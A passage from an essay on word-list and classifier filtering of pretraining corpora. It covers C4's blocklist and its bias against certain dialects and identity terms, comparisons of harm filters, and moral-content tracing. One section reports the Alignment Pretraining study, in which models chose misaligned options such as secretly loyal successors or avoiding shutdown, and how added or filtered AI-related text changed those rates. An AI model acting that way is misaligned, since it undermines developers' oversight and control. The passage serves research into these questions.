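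O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing everything the list flagged, without using the classifier. This can be reasonable if leaving unwanted text in the data does more harm than removing too much.

### When a word list is the better tool

Word lists are useful for checking the effects of another filter. A curator could count the pages containing "haram" and the pages containing "scrounger" before and after running a classifier, and a sharp fall in either count would show where to look for a problem. Penedo and colleagues examined words for religion, gender and age in their corpora in a similar way. They found that words for religions were often associated with dating in FineWeb, as in "christian dating", and that such associations were weaker in FineWeb-Edu.

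Word lists also work well for rare terms. If one page in a million mentions "lashon hara", a random sample of 460,000 pages will probably contain no examples for a classifier to learn from. A search for the phrase finds every page that uses that spelling, and someone can then read them all.

Lists also remain useful for counts that others may want to repeat years later. A saved classifier is equally repeatable, though harder to inspect. Chen and colleagues got almost identical results when they ran their prompt five times, but nobody can rerun it once the company withdraws the model.

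A small budget is a reason to use a word list only if the collection is large. At the 2025 price, having GPT-4o-mini read 10,000 passages of 500 tokens each would cost about 75 cents for the passages themselves, so there is little reason to use a list. For billions of pages, someone without access to many processors may have to use one.

Word lists can also be as accurate as language models when a category has its own vocabulary. Chen and colleagues tested their prompt on 2,436 paragraphs about traditional societies, labelled for seven kinds of cooperation. One kind was duties to family, which people almost always describe using words for relatives, such as "mother", "son" or "cousin". For this category, a method based on counting dictionary words had an AUC of 0.89, while the language model reached 0.84, or 0.85 with definitions in the prompt.

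## How word-list selection changes the contents of a corpus

Two word lists with the same precision and recall can produce very different corpora. One might miss mostly sermons, and the other mostly complaints from tenants. So a curator also needs to know how a list changes the mix of genres, speakers and topics.

In this invented example, a curator runs an inclusion list on 100,000 pages and keeps every page with a match.

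| Genre | Pages in the crawl | Match rate | Pages selected | Share of crawl | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and listings | 50,000 | 8% | 4,000 | 50% | 16% |
| News and opinion | 20,000 | 45% | 9,000 | 20% | 36% |
| Personal stories and forum posts | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 20% | 16% |
| Essays and sermons | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 5% | 16% |
| Terms of service and policies | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 5% | 16% |

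A genre's new share depends on how its match rate compares with the average, which is 25 per cent here:

share after = share before × (match rate of the genre / match rate of all pages)

The crawl has four personal stories or forum posts for every essay or sermon, but the selection has only one. Selection raises the share of genres in which writers name values and lowers the share of genres in which people mostly describe what happened. The change is smaller if the curator keeps the whole crawl and adds a second copy of the selected pages. Personal stories and forum posts then fall from 20 to 19.2 per cent of the corpus, and essays and sermons rise from 5 to 7.2 per cent.

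The same formula works for speakers and topics. For a blocklist, the curator replaces the match rate with the share of pages that survive.

### Victims and critics use the same words

A blocklist of offensive or harm-related words also removes text by people who suffered the harm or object to it, because they have to name the harm. Suppose a curator gives extra weight to pages that match the 25-word ethics list and removes pages that contain "abuse", "bitch", "slave" or "suicide". The passages below are invented.

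| Passage | Match on the ethics list | Match on the blocklist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He abused me for six years and nobody believed me. | abuse | abuse | removed |
| Nobody deserves to be called a bitch for turning a man down. | deserve | bitch | removed |
| Every slave on that estate had an equal claim to liberty. | equal, liberty | slave | removed |
| If a friend mentions suicide, stay with them and ring a doctor. | none | suicide | removed |
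| Her sort should go back where they came from. | none | none | stays |

The only passage that stays is the last, which is also the only abusive one. In the first passage, the same word causes one list to select the page and the other to remove it.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), which describes a filtering method for openly licensed training data, makes a similar objection to word lists. Writers can use a slur to discuss it, and some words on the usual lists also have innocent meanings.

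### The C4 word list

The best-documented case is C4, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl. One of their filters removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list includes slurs and words such as "porn" and "sex". Its original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

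Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 had 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This difference is expected, because a single match is enough to reject a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

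Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by their distinctive words. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, while others were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. These labels come from each cluster's main keywords, so they don't show how many individual pages were harmless.

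The researchers then searched for 22 patterns that refer to identities, such as "muslim", "female" and "gay", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. They used pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

PMI is zero if the word list removes pages with the mention at the average rate, and positive if it removes them more often. It was highest for words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual". One likely reason is that programs treating a hyphen as the end of a word find "sex" in "same-sex marriage".

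Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex relationships. Most of the sampled pages were therefore probably of the kind the list was meant to catch. The percentages are rough because the sample was small.

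The researchers classified pages by dialect using a statistical model that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data which words are typical of different groups. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages classed as African American English, 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those classed as White-aligned English. The model classifies the language of a page, so these figures don't directly show the race of the writers.

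Only 0.07 per cent of the pages in the finished C4 are in African American English. If the 42 per cent removal rate holds for the whole corpus, the list removed about 185,000 of roughly 440,000 such pages. Without the list, their share would still have been only about 0.11 per cent, so most of the scarcity must have another cause. The crawl may contain few such pages, or the other filters may have removed them. For example, C4 kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The dialect model may also detect African American English less reliably on web pages than in tweets.

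The list affected the vocabulary of T5, the Google model trained on C4. T5's tokenizer took its English vocabulary from the cleaned corpus, and it splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build corpora from web crawls, but some builders still use them. *Fietje* (2024), a report on a Dutch language model, prints a blocklist that removed every document containing any of its words. The report acknowledges that the list is strict and includes words with harmless meanings, such as "zak", which also means "bag". The list also contains "pestkop", an ordinary Dutch word for a bully, so it would remove a page that advises parents on how to help a bullied child. The report justifies the strictness on the grounds that the model had already gone through a first round of training and needed high-quality text. Other measures, such as automatic classification,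 are planned for future versions.

### Seven filters on the same crawl

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts their methods of removing harmful text into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and lists of banned sites. Many recent reports describe this filtering only vaguely, and the survey found no mention of it for some models, such as Mixtral.

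They also tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl release. A program found people's names in the text and looked up their gender and origin in a database. The category "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that three of the filters removed. The last column is calculated from these figures and the original counts.

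| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The percentages in the published results are of mentions of named people, although the caption refers to sentences removed. An actress whose name appears in 20 sentences therefore counts 20 times.

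The C4 list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, but it removed so few of either that women's share of all mentions fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The two quality filters, which reject pages that don't resemble Wikipedia or a collection of pages popular on Reddit, had a larger effect, removing far more mentions and raising women's share.

This comparison understates the word list's effect on C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4 removed the whole page. If a biography names an actress in 20 sentences and one of them includes "nude", the sentence rule removes one mention and C4's rule removes all 20. The quality filters worked on whole pages, which partly explains why they removed so much more.

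Some of the difference between women and men reflects the list's purpose. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the most common in the full sample. The C4 list's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also short for Richard. If the program ignored capital letters, accidental matches with the name may help explain why Western men lost more mentions than post-colonial men.

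A second word list in the test, a refined version of the hate-speech lexicon HateBase, removed less than 1 per cent of each group's mentions. Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it would remove sentences from histories of slavery and from ordinary biographies.

The choice of classifier also changes which text is removed. Two of the toxicity classifiers flagged similar numbers of sentences (2,155 and 2,649), but the first flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that the second did. Reporting that toxic text was removed without naming the classifier is therefore as incomplete as reporting that a moral dictionary was used without naming the dictionary.

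In a follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list matched 77 per cent of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61 per cent for women and 47 per cent for men. The researchers conclude that the filters flag transgender people and women too often, but these percentages alone don't establish this, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. If sentences about transgender people triggered at least one filter half as often as sentences about cisgender people did, the C4 list would match a smaller share of all sentences about transgender people than of all sentences about cisgender people.

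Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. This figure doesn't generalise to all flagged text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information (76 sentences), such as how to examine a wart. They would have kept 54 for their political viewpoint and 16 as first-person testimony.

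### Discussing harm and doing harm

A word list cannot easily separate a page that encourages suicide from one that helps to prevent it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) use three labels instead of two. A toxic page promotes or commits a harm, a topical page discusses one neutrally or critically, and a safe page is unrelated to it. The labels cover five kinds of harm, including self-harm, sexual harm, and hate and violence.

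They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and had it label a million pages from each of three collections. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Topical pages per toxic page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 2.7 |

On 491 pages that experts had labelled, the prompt's precision for toxic pages was 87 per cent and its recall 79 per cent. For toxic hate and violence, precision was lower at 73 per cent and recall at 61 per cent, mainly because of pages that report a hateful act without endorsing it.

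Mendu and colleagues attribute the higher topical share in C4 to filters that removed many shopping pages and so left a larger proportion of news, health and law. Although the share of topical pages, which discuss harm, doubled, their number may well have fallen. The English part of the crawl behind C4 had 1.1 billion pages before cleaning. If the measured rates apply to it, cleaning reduced the number of toxic pages from about 45 million to 8 million and the number of topical pages by a third, from about 37 million to 25 million.

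Most of this loss would come from C4's other filters, since the word list removed only about 30 million of the 735 million pages that C4 lost. For four of the five kinds of harm, the topical share was roughly twice as high in C4 as in Common Crawl, but for sexual harm it was 0.5 per cent in both. In FineWeb, the share for sexual harm was 1.4 per cent. The share may not have risen in C4 because the word list removed pages on sexual health and consent along with the pornography, although nobody has tested this directly and the rates are rounded.

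### When the order of filters matters

Quality filters and harm filters can work against each other. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, reports that web pages on sensitive subjects are mostly of high quality and mostly news articles. A quality filter would tend to keep these pages, which a harm-related blocklist would tend to remove. Quality filters also do little to remove harmful text. In the tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the filter based on OpenWebText kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, so the flagged share of the text rose by about a quarter.

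If every filter gives each page a fixed yes or no, the order of the filters affects only how much processing is needed. A page has to pass all of them, so the final corpus is the same whichever filter runs first. But many filters don't make fixed decisions, so their order can change which pages end up in the corpus.

The order in which a curator ranks pages and applies a blocklist affects which pages end up in the corpus. Suppose the curator wants the 10,000 pages with the highest rate of ethical words, and 2,000 of them also contain a word from the blocklist. If the curator applies the blocklist after ranking, 8,000 pages remain, and the shortfall is visible. If the curator applies it before ranking, lower-scoring pages fill the 2,000 places. The victims' accounts are missing in both cases, but in the second the curator can't tell from the size of the corpus.

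Some filters edit a page instead of accepting or rejecting it. C4's filters deleted lines that didn't end in punctuation, which removed many menus. Suppose the only blocklisted word on a clinic's page of advice on consent is "sex", in the menu item "Sex education". The page survives only if the program deletes the menu before it applies the blocklist.

A classifier can also reproduce an earlier filter's omissions. If a curator trains an ethics classifier on text already filtered with a blocklist, the training data contains few accounts of abuse. The classifier may then give such accounts low scores in a new crawl, even if the curator no longer uses the blocklist.

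Curators can avoid many of these problems by recording every filter's decision for each page and deleting nothing until all the filters have run. They can then count the pages that match the ethics list but would be removed by the blocklist, and read a sample of them. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list only because they had a version of the corpus that had not been filtered with it.

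### One forum, two moral profiles

Curators may also use a moral dictionary to check whether selection has changed a corpus, but the result depends on the dictionary. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) analysed posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It sorted the posts into 47 topics, such as family and marriage, and used MFD 2.0 to label the moral foundations in each post and its verdict (the highest-scoring judgement from other users).

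Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the analysis with their trained classifier, Mformer. For each topic, they calculated the share of posts and verdicts that contained each foundation. In posts about both family and marriage, MFD 2.0 had found every foundation except fairness prominent, whereas Mformer found only loyalty prominent. In the verdicts on these posts, both methods found care important, but MFD 2.0 also found sanctity important, while Mformer also found loyalty important. The results also differed for most other topics.

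The posts were the same, so the whole difference comes from the method. MFD 2.0 assigns ordinary family words to different foundations, so a post about a family will match several of them whatever the dispute is about. Mformer is probably more accurate, since it did better on texts people had labelled. But it also makes mistakes, and the comparison didn't include human labels for these posts.

A curator who relied on MFD 2.0 might conclude that the forum already supplied plenty of text about authority and sanctity, and stop looking for more. The problem is worse if the curator uses the same list for selection and measurement. Every page that an any-match rule selects contains a listed word, so the measured share of "ethical" pages is 100 per cent even if most of them are irrelevant, such as pages about county fairs. Instead, the curator could have people label a few hundred random pages from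 before and after the selection, recording each page's genre, kind of speaker and ethical relevance.

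## What the selection does to trained models

To find out whether a word list's changes to a corpus affect a model trained on it, someone has to train models on different versions of the text and compare their behaviour. The most direct test of this kind is *Alignment Pretraining*, although its word list was meant to find text about AI, not about ethics. The researchers suspected that a model trained on many stories and articles about AI systems lying or seizing power learns to expect this of an AI, and behaves that way when it takes the role of one.

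One model was trained on a corpus from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI. Others were trained on the full corpus, some with extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI.

### A blocklist for text about AI

The blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories. It removes any document that contains at least one of 221 terms, including fictional machines ("HAL 9000"), AI companies ("OpenAI"), AI safety organisations ("MIRI") and technical vocabulary ("transformer"). It also removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a word from another group, such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous".

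The two words can be anywhere in the document, so a long page that mentions a robot near the top and a dangerous road near the bottom would qualify. The program also ignores capitalization, so "MIRI" matches a person called Miri, and "transformer" matches pages about the electricity grid. Words such as "goals" count against a document that also mentions a robot, so the program would remove a report on a robot football tournament.

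The list flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the data for midtraining, a shorter final stage with longer and better documents. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominate the 20 most frequent matches, so much of the removed text was probably ordinary writing about technology. The researchers deliberately favoured recall over precision and consider the method unsuitable for training commercial models.

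The test set had 529 documents, most of them from a forum and a collection of articles about AI safety, or from web pages containing science-fiction terms. The list had to catch the 230 labelled as showing AI or another non-human intelligence in conflict with people. As with the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the test doesn't show how many relevant documents the list missed elsewhere in the crawl.

The list also removed writing about ethics. The researchers print extracts from three removed documents. One is a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, and another is an article on kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. A curator looking for ethically relevant text would have wanted both. The third is a podcast transcript, and most of its extract advertises a free course on networking.

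### What changed in the models

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. To keep the filtered corpus the same size, the researchers replaced the removed documents with extra copies of documents that had passed the filter.

The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the developers intend. In most questions, the misaligned choice would help an AI achieve almost any aim, for instance by letting it avoid being switched off.

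For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well, and a similar number in which it behaves badly. The researchers added one set or the other to the full corpus, where it made up about 1 per cent of the text. They had no documents written for the remaining 1,503 questions, to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

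The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "After" means after post-training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The "after" figures are for a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents: before | After | Questions without them: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
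| Filtered corpus | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Full corpus, bad AI added | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Full corpus, good AI added | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Filtered corpus, good AI added | 4.2 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Before post-training, filtering with the word list lowered the rate from 45 to 31 per cent on the questions with matching documents, and from 40 to 22 per cent on those without. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it much further, to 9 and 6 per cent. Filtering removed over nine times as much text as these documents added.

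The models' preference for answers in a particular position probably explains only a small part of the filter's effect. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first answer scores 50 per cent. The model trained on the full corpus had the strongest position preference, which would pull its score towards 50. But position would have to decide about three-quarters of the answers to raise a score from 31 to 45 per cent, and with most prompts the models chose the first answer between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.

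The filter changed several things at once. It removed stories about murderous machines, but also a great deal of neutral technical writing and an unknown number of pages that had nothing to do with AI. The model then trained on other pages more than once. The experiment can't show which of these changes caused the difference. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

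On a personality test given before post-training, the model trained on filtered data chose more answers associated with manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy than the model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think the filtered data contained too little text about AI systems for the model to learn how they should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

### What survived post-training

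Post-training reduced the filtered model's advantage on the questions with matching documents from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the prompt. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept more of its advantage. With the prompt used in the table, it made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the full corpus alone.

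Combining filtering with added documents worked slightly better than adding documents alone in the table. It worked slightly worse when the researchers gave no such prompt (15.6 per cent misaligned, compared with 13.2 for adding documents alone). They conclude that filtering adds too little to justify the effort and the risk of losing useful text.

Surprisingly, a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI from start to finish made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary model, which was trained without them. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of base training, the model still made misaligned choices more often than the ordinary model (about 42 per cent compared with 34).

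These differences largely remained after another round of training on coding and multiple-choice questions, but not after training on harmful advice. When the researchers trained four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, every model began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. None of the pretraining corpora consistently prevented this.

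### From AI text to ethical text

Adding ethical passages from a crawl may not work as well as adding the documents about well-behaved AI. The researchers generated those documents for particular test questions, and the documents explain why the AI rejects the bad option. They found few natural examples of text about AI behaving well. A word list can't supply such text if the crawl hardly contains any.

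The effect was also narrow. Scores on general personality traits such as agreeableness barely changed. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, reduced misaligned choices much less than the purpose-written documents did. The researchers suggest that stories devote many words to plot and scenery, and that models of this size may be unable to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

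Passages about landlords' deposits and wedding invitations are even further from the test questions, since they don't mention AI. They could still teach a model something about honesty that it applies to itself, but this experiment doesn't test that. The fiction differed from the other documents in subject, length and source as well as form, so the experiment also doesn't show that stories are useless for teaching ethics.

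### Learning to recognise harm

Removing descriptions of wrongdoing from training data may make a model worse at recognising wrongdoing. An early experiment supports this for offensive language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, another large corpus. For the main toxicity experiments, they removed documents that scored above a chosen level on Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments to detect insults, threats and obscenity.

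Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic text. However, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), they were also worse at identifying toxicity and at general tasks. The researchers had trained all the models further on the same labelled examples of offensive language before testing them, so even this training didn't make up for the missing text.

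The result is consistent with the odd behaviour of the model trained on text about badly behaved AI. In both cases, some exposure to bad behaviour seems to help a model in later training. The comparison is loose, because one experiment concerned insults and the other imaginary decisions by AI systems. But a curator who removes accounts of cruelty from a corpus meant to teach ethics similarly risks removing text that would help the model in later training.

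Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering for quality had the opposite effect from filtering for toxicity. It improved performance but increased toxic output, even though it also reduced the amount of training text. In their measurements, highly toxic documents were on average of higher quality than documents with low toxicity, and books contained both the most toxic text and some of the best. Curators therefore can't assume that a filter which improves one kind of behaviour will improve another.

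### Rewriting harmful pages

A curator can have a language model rewrite a harmful page instead of deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this for a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They considered profanity lists too crude for subtle harm, so they trained classifiers on pages that a larger model had scored from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They used two classifiers and kept the higher score to catch as many harmful pages as possible.

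They then made several changes to the training text:

- A language model rewrote potentially unsafe pages to explain the harm and its context. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
- For the most harmful pages, those scoring 4 or 5, it wrote conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a related request and explains why.
- It also turned harmful material into moral lessons in the style of ordinary web pages, which the researchers call Moral Education data.
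- The researchers inserted a special tag into harmful passages, so that the model could later steer away from text likely to need the tag.

One printed example starts from a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes the photograph in a few neutral sentences and invites readers to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that it comes from a time when people did terrible things because of racism.

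The original page contains none of the 25 words in the ethics list. The rewritten version matches "equal" and "deserve", because the parent says that everyone is equal and deserves kindness. Rewriting can therefore turn an unstated judgement into an explicit one that word lists find. It also gives every page a similar gentle voice, which could be a poor substitute for the varied voices of people who write about such events.

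The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, without lowering scores on standard language tests. But the models also refused some harmless requests. The drop reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the moral lessons contributed. Avoiding harmful answers is also only one part of ethical behaviour. A model that refuses to help with fraud can still give poor advice about whether to tell a friend the truth.

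### Moral distinctions in ordinary web text

These experiments deliberately changed the training text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that models also learn to distinguish moral themes when nobody has selected their training text for ethics. The study examined seven base models and the post-trained version of each.

They gave each model short descriptions of wrongdoing, each about one moral foundation, and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers. For care, they calculated

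care direction = average activity for care descriptions − average activity for the others

They then gave the model human-labelled Reddit comments and measured how far its activity for each comment pointed in that direction. If the model represents care as something distinct, comments about care should score higher than other comments.

They did so for every foundation in every base model. The separation was often modest, since the researchers report only that every AUC was above 0.55. Using the layer of each model where the separation was largest also makes the result look somewhat stronger. Authority was the most distinct foundation on average and loyalty the least.

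These patterns existed before post-training, which changed them. Post-training made care more distinct in one Llama model and sanctity more distinct in a Mistral model, but made all five foundations less distinct in one of the Qwen models. The researchers also added the directions to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a direction steadily increased endorsement of the matching foundation, so the models use these patterns when they answer.

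A curator therefore doesn't need a special ethics collection to teach a model to distinguish care from authority. But a model that can do this won't necessarily treat people well. The study also can't show which pages taught the model the distinction, because the companies that made these models haven't published the full training text.

### Why a matching document isn't proof of cause

OLMo is a family of models whose developers publish the training data. Farid and colleagues used OLMo to look for the sources of a model's answers to moral questions. They ran 26,382 English answers from OLMo-2-32B through OLMoTrace, a program that searches the training data for stretches of text that also occur in an answer.

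Of the documents the search retrieved for the English answers, 96.4 per cent came from pretraining, 0.8 per cent from midtraining and 2.8 per cent from post-training. More than 90 per cent came from a single collection of filtered web pages. These figures don't establish that the model learned its ethics almost entirely from the web.

Pretraining supplies most of the text a model reads. Suppose it supplies 95 per cent, and a phrase such as "the right thing to do" is equally common at every stage. Then 95 per cent of the matches will come from pretraining, even if the model learned how to apply the phrase entirely from the other 5 per cent. Pretraining's share of the matches would, at the very least, have to be higher than its share of the text to show that it had a special influence.

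The matched text may also have little to do with the judgement. About 3.1 per cent of the tokens in the answers overlapped word for word with retrieved training text. The program limited how many matches it returned and how common a matched phrase could be, so the true figure may be higher. Of the overlapping tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 per cent were in its final decision. Some matches were instructions about the format of the answer, or wording the model had repeated from the question.

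Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data almost equally. Farid and colleagues take this and the low overall overlap as signs that the model generalises from many documents instead of reciting moral verdicts. They add that a match with a document doesn't show that the document caused the judgement.

Tracing a model's advice to its training text by exact wording has the same weaknesses as a word list. A model could learn about honesty from a story about someone driving forty miles to return a wallet, even if its later advice shares no phrases with the story.

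To show that training text causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the text and see whether the behaviour changes. They also need a control, because extra training on any thoughtful writing might have an effect. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a small experiment with such a control. The researchers further trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on long, carefully reasoned texts about decisions in which the welfare of people, nature and AI is connected. They trained a second copy on the same amount of similar writing without that subject.

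The original model found an option that was good for all three parties in 22 of 40 test scenarios about the environment. The copy trained on the welfare texts did so in 33, and the control copy in 17. This suggests that the subject of the texts mattered, not just the extra training. The evidence is limited to one base model and one training run for each version, and the texts were written for the training rather than selected from a crawl.

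A curator could use the same design to test an ethics word list by training one copy of a model on pages the list selected and another on pages of similar length and genre that it didn't select. If the copies behaved alike, the list would have added nothing useful beyond the extra training. Such a test needn't be expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training a model from scratch cost about $35,000, but adding the documents about well-behaved AI in a final stage of only a billion tokens reduced misaligned choices to about 1 per cent before post-training and 15 per cent afterwards.

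That shortcut works only for an inclusion list. An existing model has already been trained on the pages that a blocklist would remove, so testing a blocklist means training a new model without them.
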